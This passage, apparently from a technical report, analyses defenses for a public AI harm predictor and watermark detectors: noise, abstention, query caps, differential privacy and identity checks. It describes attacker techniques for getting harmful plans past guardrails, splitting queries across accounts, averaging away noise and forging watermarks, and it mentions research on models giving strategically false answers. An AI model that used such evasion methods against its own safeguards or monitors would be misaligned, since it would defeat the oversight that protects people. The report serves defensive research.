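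The harm depends on the kind of false answer. ProAct's coded nonsense would confuse an honest user but probably wouldn't lead to a dangerous decision. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) includes instructions for a model to give confident, realistic answers with wrong quantities, temperatures or timings. A chemist who followed such an answer to prevent a dangerous reaction could be injured. A false probability is more like these realistic answers, because a user can't tell from the number 0.2 percent alone that it is meaningless.

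As that paper's title suggests, false answers also interfere with safety testing. A tester who receives convincing but useless instructions may conclude that the model has revealed something dangerous.

Even users who never receive a false answer are worse off if they know that some answers are false. Suppose one in every 100 answers of "0.1 percent" is given for a plan whose true risk is 10 percent. The average risk behind that answer is then about 0.2 percent, so a careful user has to assume twice the stated risk every time. Keeping the practice secret could protect users' trust, but it would conflict with the honesty and audit requirements for Scientist AI.

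### Withholding the answer instead

The alternative to altering a prediction is to abstain, as the guardrail does when it returns "no prediction". Under the marking scheme in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a study of deception by language models, openly declining to disclose something isn't deceptive, but withholding information to create or preserve a false impression is. Abstaining also lets an honest user ask an expert, and lets Bengio and colleagues' system switch to a safe fallback. A false score prompts neither response, because nobody knows that anything is wrong.

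Abstention also has the drawback of leaving wrongly suspected users without help, though they at least know they have not been helped. Unlike a convincing false answer, it also lets a user searching for harmful plans infer that a plan may be dangerous, and a user trying to get a plan past a guardrail infer that the plan needs changing.

A provider can weaken the first signal without lying by also withholding answers about some harmless plans. In the running example, suppose the guardrail withholds answers about the 2.3 percent of plans with the highest risks. If the system also withholds answers about 21 percent of the other plans, chosen at random, only one blank in ten will stand for a dangerous plan. This gives as much protection as the false leads did, and honest users lose the same number of answers, but nobody gets a false number. The provider can announce the policy openly, because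 knowing about it doesn't help anyone tell which blanks stand for dangerous plans. The random choice has to stay the same when a user repeats or rewords a question. Random withholding does nothing against guardrail-passing search, since a blocked user still knows to try something else.

*Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (2025) describes a system that addresses that second signal without deception. The system updates itself as rewritten requests arrive, so that it refuses small rewrites of a refused request too. Against five automated jailbreak attacks on three language models, it did significantly better than five earlier defenses that also work by rewriting requests. A harm predictor's guardrail could similarly become stricter about plans that resemble one it has just blocked. But honest users also revise their plans after a refusal, and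 a stricter guardrail might block the safer version.

Refusals can also be made less frustrating. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues asked 480 people to rate 3,840 pairs of requests and replies. The way a chatbot declined mattered far more to them than their own reasons for asking, and the best approach was to give general information without actionable details. A harm predictor could likewise name the kind of harm it predicted, such as damage to patient records, without releasing the probability. That would help an honest user fix the plan, but it would also show someone trying to get a harmful plan past the guardrail which part to disguise.

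## Limits on how much one user can learn

Each reply gives the user some information, even if the system adds noise, alters its scores or withholds them. Noise reduces the amount per reply, but a user with unlimited queries can make up for that by asking more. A provider that relies on noise therefore also needs a query budget, which limits how many questions one user may ask. A tight budget hurts honest users too, so the provider has to know the smallest number of questions a harmful search could need to succeed.

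### What one noisy score can reveal

Information theory measures what an answer reveals in bits. One bit is enough to halve a list of equally likely possibilities, so singling out one plan in a million takes about 20 bits. If the true scores have a variance of 1, as in the running example, and the system adds fresh, bell-shaped noise, one score reveals on average at most

$$\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\right)\ \text{bits}$$

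Dividing 20 bits by this amount gives the smallest number of queries that could single out the plan. The table's last column shows how the same noise would affect a guardrail that relied on the noisy scores.

| Noise level | Most that one score reveals | Fewest queries to find one plan in a million | Wrong verdicts at a margin of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.16 bits | 18 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 0.5 bits | 40 | 16% |
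| 2 | 0.16 bits | 124 | 31% |
| 5 | 0.028 bits | 705 | 42% |

Even noise that makes a guardrail almost useless raises the minimum only to about 700 queries, which a program could send in minutes.

These figures assume that the user starts out thinking all million plans equally likely and can guess the next plan's score only to within a standard deviation of 1. Scores that are harder to guess can reveal more. If the standard deviation is 2, a score with noise of 0.5 reveals up to 2.04 bits. The figures also assume that the user sees only scores. An exact verdict can add up to one bit however noisy the score is, so releasing exact verdicts lowers the minimum at a noise level of 5 from 705 queries to 20. A user looking for any one of 1,000 dangerous plans among the million needs only half as many bits, which takes at least 9 queries at a noise level of 0.5.

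Real searches need many more queries than this minimum. To reach it, each question would have to split the remaining plans about evenly, but a question about a single plan usually rules out only that plan. If only one of a million plans is dangerous and the other plans' scores don't help locate it, the user has to ask about half a million plans on average, even without noise. A harm predictor may be easier to search than an image classifier because it can estimate the probability of a general statement, so one question about a family of plans can rule out many of them at once.

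The bound therefore can't show that a practical query budget is safe. At a noise level of 0.5, it allows a user to learn up to 1,161 bits from 1,000 queries, far more than the 20 needed. Any protection such a budget provides has to come from the inefficiency of real searches.

### Differential privacy

Database researchers have a similar problem. A hospital may want to publish statistics about its patients without revealing anyone's diagnosis. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2006), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, worked out how much noise this takes. They considered two databases, $x$ and $x'$, that differ in only one person's record, and required every possible series of replies $t$ to be nearly as likely with one database as with the other:

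$$\left|\ln\frac{\Pr[T(x)=t]}{\Pr[T(x')=t]}\right|\le\varepsilon$$

Here $T$ is the series of replies that the user sees, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. This guarantee, now called differential privacy, holds whatever the user already knows and however they choose their questions.

The amount of noise needed depends on the question's sensitivity, which is the most the true answer can change when one record changes. One patient can change the number of people with diabetes by at most 1, so that count has a sensitivity of 1. For a question with sensitivity $S$, noise with an average size of $S/\varepsilon$ is enough if it follows the right distribution. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the published count will typically be off by about 10, which hardly matters in a hospital with 100,000 patients.

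Each reply weakens the protection. In the worst case the losses add up, so $k$ replies that each have a guarantee of $\varepsilon$ have a joint guarantee of only $k\varepsilon$. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2015), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, found the exact limit on how far the guarantee can weaken as a user asks more questions, and showed that some systems reach it. The averaging formula implies a similar loss for a harm predictor. For 1,000 noisy answers about one plan to reveal no more than a single answer with noise of 0.5, a provider has to raise the noise in each answer to about 16.

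### Reconstructing secrets from noisy answers

*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) describes two results that Dinur and Nissim published in 2003 about what happens when a database gives too many answers with too little noise. The database holds one secret about each of $n$ people, such as whether they have a certain disease, and the attacker knows everything else in it. The attacker asks how many people in various groups have the disease, and each reply is off by at most $\alpha n$.

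In the first result, the attacker asks about every possible group and then picks any list of secrets that fits all the replies. If every reply is within $\alpha n$ of the truth, this list is wrong about at most $4\alpha n$ people. A list that wrongly cleared more than $2\alpha n$ people would not fit the reply about the group made up of exactly those people, and the same goes for people wrongly marked as ill. So when every reply is off by as much as 5 percent of $n$, the attacker still recovers at least 80 percent of the secrets. But the attacker has to ask about $2^n$ groups, which is about $10^{30}$ for only 100 people.

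The second attack is practical. It queries random groups, needs a number of queries roughly proportional to $n$, and works if the errors are much smaller than $\sqrt n$. For 10,000 people, that means errors well below 100, or 1 percent of the total. A related version still works efficiently when a quarter of the replies have large errors, which suggests that adding occasional false answers would do little to stop it. Cohen and colleagues report that the US Census Bureau demonstrated the danger on a large scale in 2018 and adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census as a result.

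In these attacks, the attacker learns about individuals by combining answers about many overlapping groups, so no question has to single out a person. If each part of a plan adds a roughly fixed amount to the score, somebody could learn about the parts in the same way, much as a surrogate does when it learns from scores for many different plans. But in real plans a step may be harmless alone and dangerous after another one, so the numbers of queries in these theorems don't carry over.

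### Why private records don't hide dangerous plans

Differential privacy is poorly suited to calibrating the noise in a harm predictor because it is meant to hide facts about individuals while revealing facts about populations. Dwork and colleagues don't consider it a breach of privacy if a database shows that smoking is linked to heart disease, even though anyone who knows that someone smokes can then better estimate that person's risk of heart disease.

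Whether a plan is dangerous is usually a general fact that can be learned without any one training document. For example, a warning that two cleaning products give off a toxic gas when mixed may appear in thousands of documents, and a predictor trained without any one of them would give almost the same answer. A tiny amount of noise can therefore hide the influence of a single document, but the predictor would still reveal the danger of the mixture as clearly as before. Differential privacy would help only if the dangerous knowledge came from one or a few records, such as an unpublished recipe in the training data.

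A provider could instead treat each plan's danger as the secret and add enough noise to hide it. Suppose it wants to stop anyone from telling whether a plan's risk is 0.1 percent or 10 percent. The two differ by 4.7 in log-odds, so an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5 requires noise with an average size of 9.4. Noise of that size can turn a risk of 1 percent into 99 percent or into about one in a million. A safety check has to tell such plans apart, so adding enough noise to hide their danger makes the predictor useless.

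### Reusing a test set

Noise provably restrains one kind of adaptive search. Suppose a researcher sets aside 1,000 yes-or-no questions to test a classifier, checks the score after every adjustment, and keeps whatever raises it. The classifier gradually adapts to chance features of those questions, and its score stops showing how well it would do on new ones.

The effect can be large even for someone with no skill. Suppose they submit 500 lists of random guesses, reverse every answer on the lists that scored below half, and take a majority vote on each question. The combined list gets about 71 percent of the test questions right, although it would get only 50 percent of new ones right.

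If the system adds noise with a standard deviation of 50 questions to every score it reports, the noise mostly hides the chance variation in the scores of random lists, which has a standard deviation of about 16 questions. The same trick then gets only about 57 percent. A classifier that can answer 70 percent of new questions still stands out, because it scores about 200 questions above chance.

The definition of differential privacy leads to a limit that holds for every strategy. If the replies are differentially private with respect to the test questions, replacing one test question with a new one of the same kind changes the probability of any result of the search by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. On average, then,

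$$\text{score on the test} \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\times\text{score on new questions}$$

With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, a classifier that is no better than chance can't have an expected test score above about 55 percent, no matter how someone searched for it. This is a true limit on what the searcher can achieve, unlike the upper bounds for attacks on image classifiers.

The $\varepsilon$ has to cover the whole search, so if ten replies share it equally, each needs noise averaging 100 questions, or 10 percentage points. With a million test questions, the system could give 10,000 replies with noise at the same 10-point average. The protection depends on both a limit on queries and a large amount of data behind each reply.

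A user trying to get a plan past a guardrail resembles a researcher who overfits to a test set, since both look for cases where the score is better than the truth. Scientist AI's slower mode could have this weakness if the operator reused one secret sample of explanatory statements for every query. A user could then gradually fit a harmful plan to the gaps in that sample. Suitable noise would limit how far this could go, but it wouldn't help against a hazard that every statement in the sample missed, because replacing any one of them would change nothing. Many of a predictor's errors may be shared in this way.

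The result helps a user who is searching for harmful plans. It limits how much of a plan's high score can come from accidental errors, so the plans the predictor rates as dangerous are more likely to be dangerous.

### Answers that are harmless one at a time

*Why Privacy Needs Composition* warns that it is easy to argue that one piece of information is harmless, but that this intuition breaks down when somebody can combine many pieces. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, studied this problem in language models. They imagine a user who wants the answer to a forbidden question and already has some idea of it. If the model's replies raise the user's confidence in the right answer from $p_0$ to $p_1$, the leakage is

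$$p_1\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

The factor $p_1$ in front gives more weight to users who end up nearly certain. Raising a user's confidence from 10 to 90 percent leaks a hundred times as much as raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 percent, although both increases are ninefold.

In one set of experiments, a program that asked only innocuous-looking questions obtained an average leakage of 0.95 on biology questions that a safety filter had rated unsafe. A program that tried to force a forbidden answer obtained 0.43 when the same small model wrote the questions for both. The innocuous-looking questions also set off the filter less often, 0.34 times per attack compared with 1.15. These results show that checking each reply separately can miss most of what a user learns. They can't be used to predict how much a harm predictor's scores would leak, because the experiments used multiple-choice questions and text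 replies.

Glukhov and colleagues then considered a defense that limits the expected leakage of each reply to $\varepsilon$. They proved that the total leakage of $k$ replies is at most $k\varepsilon$ plus a term for how strongly the replies depend on one another. To see why the extra term is necessary, suppose one reply gives ten random digits and another gives the digits to add to them to get a safe's code. Each reply is worthless alone, so $\varepsilon$ can be zero, but together they reveal the whole code.

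The extra term disappears if the answers are independent, or fully determined, given what the user is trying to find out. A harm predictor's answers about different steps of one plan may not meet either condition. The theorem also assumes a fixed set of questions, whereas a user searching for a plan chooses each question based on the last answer.

One proposed defense of this kind answers only some of the time. The system calculates the largest leakage $L$ that any single reply could cause, gives the real answer with probability $\varepsilon/L$, and otherwise returns a useless reply, such as an empty one. Suppose $L$ is 2 and the provider wants 100 independent replies to leak at most 1 in total. Then $\varepsilon$, the leakage allowed per reply, is 0.01, and the system answers one question in 200 on average. A user who asked the same question 200 times would get one real answer on average,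 so the defense still needs a limit on queries.

Honest users also get an answer only once in 200 tries under this defense. Glukhov and colleagues prove a more general limit on how much honest users can learn under any defense that keeps leakage below $\varepsilon$. The limit is low when an honest user's question and starting beliefs closely resemble a malicious user's, unless the replies mostly make the malicious user more confident of something harmless. Honest users with unrelated questions can still learn a lot, so a toxicologist would lose much more than someone asking about the weather.

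### A risk budget for the whole sequence

Bengio and colleagues address the same problem with a limit, $A_{\text{safe}}$, on Scientist AI's whole run of answers. They say a real deployment must first establish how the separate increases in log-odds combine. If the deployment will release only a limited number of answers, it could then divide $A_{\text{safe}}$ among them, using either a fixed threshold for each answer or a running risk budget.

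Suppose $A_{\text{safe}}$ is 1, the system will release 1,000 answers, and the increases add up. If each answer gets an equal share, the guardrail has to withhold any answer that raises the odds of harm by more than about 0.1 percent. A running budget is more flexible because it subtracts only the predicted increase from each answer. If 999 routine answers each add 0.0002, they use about 0.2 and leave about 0.8 for a riskier one.

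Privacy researchers already use such budgets. A lecture from OpenDP, a project that develops privacy software, describes a filter that starts with a total $\varepsilon$ and subtracts the amount each answer uses. It rejects any question that would use more than the remaining amount. The total guarantee is proven to hold even if the user chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers.

Nobody has such a proof for harm. The filter can calculate how much of the budget each answer uses from the question and the noise, but a harm budget has to rely on the predictor's own estimates of added harm. A user trying to get past the guardrail looks for questions on which those estimates are too low, so the budget subtracts too little for those answers. The predictor also has to account for earlier answers. In the example of the safe, it should assign the full harm of revealing the code to the second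 set of digits, but it can do so only with the information that the user already has the first.

A refusal also reveals more under a harm budget than it does from the server that Dwork and colleagues describe. That server may refuse a question that is too sensitive, but the user could have calculated the sensitivity in advance, so the refusal reveals nothing about the data. When a harm budget runs out depends on the predicted harm of the user's plans. A user who has asked many routine questions and is cut off right after one about a particular plan can infer that this plan used a lot of the budget and is therefore probably dangerous.

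The operator must also decide whether to give each user a separate budget or have all users share one. $A_{\text{safe}}$ covers everything the system releases, so giving each of a million users a budget of 1 could allow far more harm in total. If all users shared one budget, a single heavy user could exhaust it for everyone. Bengio and colleagues mention resetting the budget after each episode as another possibility, which would help honest users but give a patient attacker a new budget every time. They leave the choice to future work.

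### Query caps and multiple accounts

A cap on the number of queries is much simpler than a risk budget, since the provider only has to count queries. In principle, it also works well with noise, which raises the number of queries a search needs. The next table uses the searches from the running example with a noise level of 0.5. The first search keeps the best of many varied plans, and the other two raise a plan's log-odds by 2 through edits of 0.1 each.

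| Search | Queries without noise | Queries with noise | Accounts needed at 500 queries each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 varied plans, or an equally good result | 100 | 240 | 1 |
| Small edits, half of which help | 80 | 710 | 2 |
| Small edits, a tenth of which help | 400 | 100,000 | 200 |

A cap of 500 queries per account would stop none of these searches without noise, but with noise it stops a single account from completing either search that uses small edits. The effect is greatest when good edits are rare. Doubling the noise level would quadruple the queries in the last row to about 400,000, so the user would need 800 accounts.

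A user with several accounts can get around the cap by splitting the queries among them. Averaging is especially easy to split, because each account can ask about every version of the plan once without repeating a question. The roughly 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident could have made the 100,000 queries in the last row by making 84 each. The provider can make this harder by giving every account the same fixed noise, though extra accounts still provide more queries.

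Caps also conflict with the needs of honest users. A company's AI agents may propose thousands of actions a day, and the guardrail has to check all of them. Such a company might use more queries in a morning than the second search in the table needs. The provider could cap only the scores and leave verdicts unlimited, but a user can also learn from exact verdicts. If the provider caps verdicts too, an agent that reaches the limit has to stop working or continue unchecked.

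### Detecting related queries

The provider could instead look at how a user's questions are related. Someone who improves a plan through small edits leaves a long chain of nearly identical questions, and noise makes the chain longer. In the second search in the table, a detector would have 710 related questions to examine instead of 80. When the detector finds a chain, the provider could slow the user down, add more noise or ask a person to review the account.

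A chain is weak evidence of bad intent, however, since planning agents and safety researchers revise their plans in the same way. The direction of the revisions is better evidence, because an honest agent usually tries to make its plan safer, whereas a harm-seeking user's plans become more dangerous with each revision. It is harder to recognise a user who is searching for a harmful plan that will pass the guardrail, because the scores fall just as they do for an honest agent. The detector would have to identify that the plan is still harmful despite its falling score, and a predictor that could reliably do so would not have given the plan a low score.

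Searches that don't leave a chain of related questions are also hard to detect. A user who asks about 240 completely different plans might look like a company with varied business. If a search is split among accounts, each account contains only a few of the questions, so the provider would need to compare questions across users. That requires keeping and analysing everyone's questions, which may include confidential plans.

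### Exact answers for verified users

Much of the difficulty comes from not knowing who is asking. A question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise could come from a vaccine researcher or from someone trying to make a virus harder to stop. Both would use the same words, and either could invent an explanation for asking. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes that AI companies check a person's identity or qualifications to decide who may see sensitive answers.

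In Wybitul's scheme, experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories and choose how to verify users for each. A moderately risky category might need only an identity check, while a more dangerous one could require a biosafety certificate. When the model produces an answer in a restricted category, the system checks whether the user has the right credentials. If not, it can refuse and list the missing ones. When the classification is uncertain, it can instead keep a more detailed log and review the answer before releasing it.

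The operator of a harm predictor could also vary the precision of its answers by user. Anonymous users might see only noisy scores, with a strict limit on how much they can learn, while a certified toxicologist could get exact scores and a much higher limit. Exact scores would let the toxicologist tell which of two storage methods was safer, and would let safety testers measure the predictor's real errors. The guardrail would still use exact scores to check every user's actions.

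Verification would also strengthen query caps, because each extra account would require another identity. To open 200 accounts, an attacker would have to find 200 people willing to lend their names, or steal that many identities, and both leave traces that investigators can follow. The fee itself wouldn't deter anyone, since Wybitul puts the one-time cost of an identity check at less than $2 per user, or less than $400 for 200 accounts.

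The inconvenience might be small for a general chatbot. Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every question related to pathogens would affect only 0.85 percent of queries. This figure is a poor guide to the effect on a harm predictor, since most of its honest users would be asking about possible harm. The proposal is also untested. Its verification rules could exclude researchers in countries that don't issue the required certificates, and linking questions to real names creates a risk of surveillance and leaks.

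If the system requires verification only for answers it would otherwise refuse, honest users can get more answers without losing access to any. Safety then depends on how well the checks keep malicious people out. A malicious employee with a valid certificate, or a thief using that employee's account, would get exact scores and could complete the search in the last row of the table with 400 queries instead of 100,000. The provider would therefore need to cap and monitor even the accounts it trusts most.

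## Noise in watermark detectors that anyone can query

Identity checks don't suit a service that anyone must be able to query, and watermark detectors are becoming such a service. A watermark is a hidden signal added to a picture, recording or text so that people can later tell where it came from. Kalker, Linnartz and Van Dijk (1998), in *Watermark estimation through detector analysis*, describe two conflicting requirements. Machines should be able to detect the mark easily, but only someone who knows a secret parameter should be able to remove it without badly damaging the content.

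In *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*, Lee and Chang (2026) expect publicly accessible detectors to become the norm, partly because of transparency rules in the EU's AI Act. Anyone can already check a picture for SynthID, the watermark in the output of Google's Gemini models. Google and Anthropic have also announced detection services that programs can query.

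Like a harm predictor, a watermark detector computes a score, compares it with a threshold and gives everyone the same answers. A newspaper checking whether a photograph is AI-generated queries the detector once, while an attacker changes the picture slightly and queries it again, either to remove a watermark or to forge one. Removing a watermark resembles guardrail-passing search because the attacker has to lower the score while preserving the content's value. Forging one resembles harm-seeking search because the attacker has to raise the score, although a forger wants a false detection and a harm-seeking user wants an accurate prediction.

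A watermark detector's score measures a different kind of thing from a harm predictor's. A watermark is a secret pattern its owner invented, so an attacker can learn about it only from the detector or from marked content. A plan's danger is a fact about the world, which a user may also learn from a textbook or by testing the plan on a copy of the target. A watermark's owner can also choose a pattern that is easy to detect and replace it if somebody works it out, but nobody can change facts such as which chemicals are toxic.

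### Random verdicts near the threshold

The problem is much older than AI-generated pictures. In *Analysis of the Sensitivity Attack against Electronic Watermarks in Images*, Linnartz and van Dijk (1998) worked out that each yes-or-no answer from a detector reveals up to one bit about the watermark, and proposed a way to reduce this leakage by orders of magnitude. A Philips patent by Linnartz, Maes and colleagues, *Device for optically scanning a record carrier*, describes such a defense in detail.

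In the patent's example, the owner adds a small secret amount $w(n)$ to each of a picture's $N$ pixels. To test a picture with pixel values $x(n)$, the detector computes

$$y=\frac1N\sum_{n} x(n)\,w(n)$$

and reports a watermark if $y$ exceeds a threshold. An attacker can spoil a marked picture until it sits right at the threshold, where changing a single pixel can flip the verdict. Each flip gives away something about the secret amount at that pixel, and the attacker can eventually subtract an estimate of the whole pattern from the original picture.

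Linnartz and colleagues therefore replace the sharp threshold with a band from $y_1$ to $y_2$. The detector always reports a watermark above the band and never below it. Inside the band it decides at random, for example with

$$P(\text{watermark found})=\frac{y-y_1}{y_2-y_1}$$

If $y_2$ is the old threshold, the detector still finds every marked picture it found before, and the only extra errors are false alarms. The detector can also use fixed noise by computing its random number from the picture.

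The patent claims that this raises the attacker's workload by several orders of magnitude but reports no experiment. The claim is plausible for an attacker who tests one pixel at a time. Suppose raising or lowering a pixel moves the score up or down by 1 percent of the band's width. If every query gets a new random number, the attacker needs about 6,800 queries per pixel to determine, with a 5 percent chance of error, which way it moves the score. For 400 pixels, that is 2.7 million queries. An exact detector would reveal the same information in roughly 400 queries.

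But an attacker could change all 400 pixels at random in every query and then work out which changes tended to coincide with the answer "watermark found". This takes only about 6,800 queries in total, because each answer gives a little information about every pixel. Tying the random number to the picture wouldn't prevent this, since every query uses a different picture. The attack works because the score is a simple sum over pixels. The risk of a plan usually isn't a simple sum over its steps, so this kind of defense could delay a search for plans longer than it delays an attack on a watermark.

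### What a detector gains and loses

El Choubassi and Moulin (2006), in *On the fundamental tradeoff between watermark detection performance and robustness*, found that the number of queries an attacker needs generally grows only in proportion to the size of the picture, both for detectors that compute simple sums and for a wide class of others. They proposed randomizing the detector as a remedy, accepting that this would make it less reliable. In *Sensitivity Analysis Attacks Against Randomized Detectors* (2007), they reported a successful attack on randomized detectors.

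*On Reliability and Security of Randomized Detectors Against Sensitivity Analysis Attacks* (2009) concluded that randomness is not a complete defense. It gave a general procedure for reducing a randomized detector to an equivalent one without randomness, whose weaknesses the randomized detector inherits. With the patent's band, for example, an attacker can score a picture by how often the detector returns "watermark found", just as an attacker can score a plan by its pass rate under a noisy guardrail.

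El Choubassi and Moulin put numbers on the trade-off in a companion paper, *Joint Detection-Estimation Games for Sensitivity Analysis Attacks*. They describe a picture by $n$ values $x_i$, and the watermark adds a secret amount $w_i$ to each. The detector computes

$$t=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{q(x_i-w_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where $q$ is its assumption about how common each value is in ordinary pictures. The score is high if the picture would look more ordinary with the watermark subtracted. The detector is most reliable when $q$ matches real pictures, but a designer can choose a slightly wrong $q$ on purpose if it tells attackers less.

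They measure reliability by a number $\beta$, which guarantees that the average chance of a wrong verdict is at most $e^{-n\beta}$. The attacker finds pictures that sit on the threshold by repeatedly halving a range, and each of these gives a slightly inaccurate measurement of $t$. After a large number $\rho$ of measurements for each secret amount, the variance of the attacker's estimate is at least

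$$\frac{1}{\rho J}$$

where $J$ is the Fisher information, a standard measure of how much one measurement reveals. The designer wants a large $\beta$ and a small $J$. The table gives their results for one model of image data. The last two columns follow from the formulas and compare each detector with the most reliable one.

| Detector | $\beta$ | $J$ | Picture values needed for the same error bound | Measurements the attacker needs |
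|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most reliable | 0.00699 | 3,183 | 1 | 1 |
| Slightly wrong $q$ | 0.00693 | 1,204 | 1.01 times as many | 2.6 times as many |
| More wrong $q$ | 0.00658 | about 411 | 1.06 times as many | 7.7 times as many |

This favors the defender, who loses about 6 percent in reliability while the attacker has to take nearly eight times as many measurements. The most reliable detector is easy to attack because its score responds very sharply to the watermark when a picture value is near zero, and the attacker can send test pictures made up of such values. A wrong $q$ makes that response less sharp.

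However, none of this gain comes from random noise, and a harm predictor can't reproduce it. A watermark detector can use any score that usually gives the right verdict, but a harm predictor's score has to be the log-odds of harm. The figures also come from a calculation rather than an actual attack, and a factor of eight is small for an attacker who automates the queries.

An attacker can supply some of the randomness that averaging needs, which matters for fixed noise. El Choubassi and Moulin's attacker starts each search from a random place, so the measurement errors differ each time, even for the same test picture. The attacker then averages the errors.

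### Noise on a text detector's scores

The closest test of noise on a public service comes from Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*. They studied three watermarks for text written by language models. One of them, KGW, uses a secret key and the preceding token (a word or part of a word) to sort the vocabulary into a green half and a red half, and then makes the model favor green tokens. Somebody without the key can't tell which tokens are green. The detector counts the green tokens $g$ among all $l$ tokens and computes

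$$z=\frac{g-l/2}{\tfrac12\sqrt{l}}$$

Ordinary text scores about 0, and the detector reports a watermark when the score is above 4. For a text of 200 tokens, that means at least 129 green tokens, or about 64 percent.

Pang and colleagues forged the watermark one token at a time. They used an ordinary language model to generate three candidates for each token, queried the detector with them and kept the one with the highest score. This worked for 98 percent of texts and took about three queries per token, or roughly 600 for a 200-token text.

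Their defense adds Gaussian noise to $z$, an idea borrowed from differential privacy. They scaled the noise to the largest change in $z$ that replacing one token can cause. With the noise multiplier set to 4, the success rate for forging the KGW watermark on Llama-2-7B fell from 98 percent to zero, while the detector's accuracy fell only from 98.2 to 97.2 percent. For the other watermarks and a second model, they report success rates of around 20 percent or lower. They chose each noise level by its results against this attack, allowing accuracy to fall by at most 2 percentage points.

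The defense works so well because the noise can be much larger than the effect of one token and still much smaller than the distance between an average unmarked text and the threshold. In a text of 200 tokens, replacing one token changes $z$ by at most 0.28. If the noise level is four times that, about 1.1, an attacker who compares a green candidate with a red one picks the wrong one 46 percent of the time. Choosing among three candidates this way would produce about 53 percent green tokens, far short of the 64 percent required. An average unmarked text scores 4 below the threshold, which is several times the noise level.

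A watermark score counts tokens, so no single token changes it much, but changing one word of a plan can move a harm predictor's log-odds by several units. Noise scaled to the largest effect of one word would exceed the margins of most safety checks.

### Repeated queries and lucky texts

Pang and colleagues used fixed noise, computed from the text and a secret key, and didn't test an attacker who tries to average out the noise. Their attacker used the same procedure with and without noise. They note that an attacker could replace several tokens at once to make the differences larger, but expect this to take many more queries.

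Noise of this size also lets some texts pass by luck. If unmarked scores follow a standard bell curve, about one unmarked text in 32,000 scores above 4 without noise, and about one in 250 does with it. Someone who kept rewording a text would therefore need about 250 queries on average to find a version the detector accepts, fewer than the original attack used. Because the same text always gets the same noise, that version would pass every time. The provider could restore the old false-alarm rate by raising the threshold to about 6, but most of the watermarked examples that Pang and colleagues print score lower than that. These are calculated estimates that assume a noise level of exactly 1.1. Nobody seems to have retested the defense, so it is unclear how well it would work against such an attacker.

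The noise was less effective against watermark removal. Without noise, Pang and colleagues could use the detector's scores to remove the KGW watermark from every text by choosing tokens that lowered the score. Noise makes these choices nearly random, but choosing randomly among likely tokens also removes a watermark fairly well, since ordinary text doesn't have one.

Noise is thus a better defense when random changes lead away from what the attacker wants. A forger needs a rare pattern of tokens and won't reach it by chance. A user searching for harmful plans is in a similar position if such plans are rare. A user trying to get a dangerous plan past a guardrail has an easier task than the forger but a harder one than someone removing a watermark, because random changes may lower the plan's harm score but will often stop the plan from working.

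Pang and colleagues recommend combining noise with query limits, identity checks and monitoring for suspicious behavior. Some of these measures conflict with privacy. *VOW* (2026) describes a detection service that cannot read submitted texts, and acknowledges that it therefore cannot look for related queries. A harm predictor that kept companies' plans secret from its own operator would have the same difficulty.

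### Keeping the test secret

A provider can also give exact answers but make the test random and secret. Suppose a guardrail has 100 ways of asking whether a plan is harmful. For each plan, it secretly picks ten at random and blocks the plan if any of the ten answers indicates harm. The random choice doesn't affect the result for a plan that gets the same answer to all 100 questions. A disguised harmful plan that looks safe on 50 of the questions passes about one time in 1,700, and one that looks safe on 90 passes about a third of the time.

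Unlike noise on the answer, this randomness can change the result only for plans on which the questions disagree, and those are likely to include disguised plans. Asking all 100 questions would be stricter, but the secret choice gives much of the same protection with a tenth of the computing. The secret choice does not protect against harm-seeking search.

If the guardrail chooses its questions again at every attempt, a user whose plan fools 90 questions needs only about three attempts on average. Pang and colleagues found a similar weakness in watermarks that use one of several secret keys, chosen at random. One attack learns the watermark's pattern from marked text, and using three keys instead of one cut its success rate from 91 to 13 percent. But an attacker can also send the same prompt many times and see which tokens come up most often, which approximates what the model would write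 without a watermark. This second attack removed the watermark from 36 percent of texts with three keys and from over 97 percent with more than seven.

A secret that never changes has the opposite problem, because an attacker can learn it gradually and then use it indefinitely. Lee and Chang demonstrate this for watermarks in AI-generated pictures. An image generator starts from a long list of random numbers, and the watermark is encoded in their signs. An earlier defense scrambled every picture's list with the same secret transformation. It came with a proof that an efficient attacker without access to the detector could do no better than add random noise to the picture. Lee and Chang show that an attacker who can send the detector a batch of queries can recover the transformation. The attacker can prepare all the queries in advance, so they are easy to split among many accounts.

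Their own scheme uses a new secret transformation for every picture. They prove that an efficient attacker with a batch of queries can do essentially no better than someone who adds undirected noise about 1.4 times as large. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who chooses each query after seeing the last answer. A harm predictor's provider would still want a result like this, because access to the detector barely helps the attacker even without noise in the verdicts. But the scheme depends on the provider making each marked picture and hiding a new secret in it. The users of a harm predictor write the plans themselves, so the provider can't hide secrets in them.

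Companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer's sequence could be hazardous. This screening is closer to harm prediction than watermark detection is, because it checks for real danger rather than a signal that the screener planted. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) describes SecureDNA, which compares parts of each order with a secret database of hazards and predicted variants that would work the same way. The number and pattern of matches can reveal somebody who is trying to work out what the database contains, and approved laboratories get tokens that let them order specific hazards. A harm predictor could also use close monitoring and verified exceptions, but it has no complete list of harmful plans to keep secret.

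### Experiments on harm predictors

None of the experiments described so far added noise to a model that predicts the consequences of plans, and perhaps no published experiment has.

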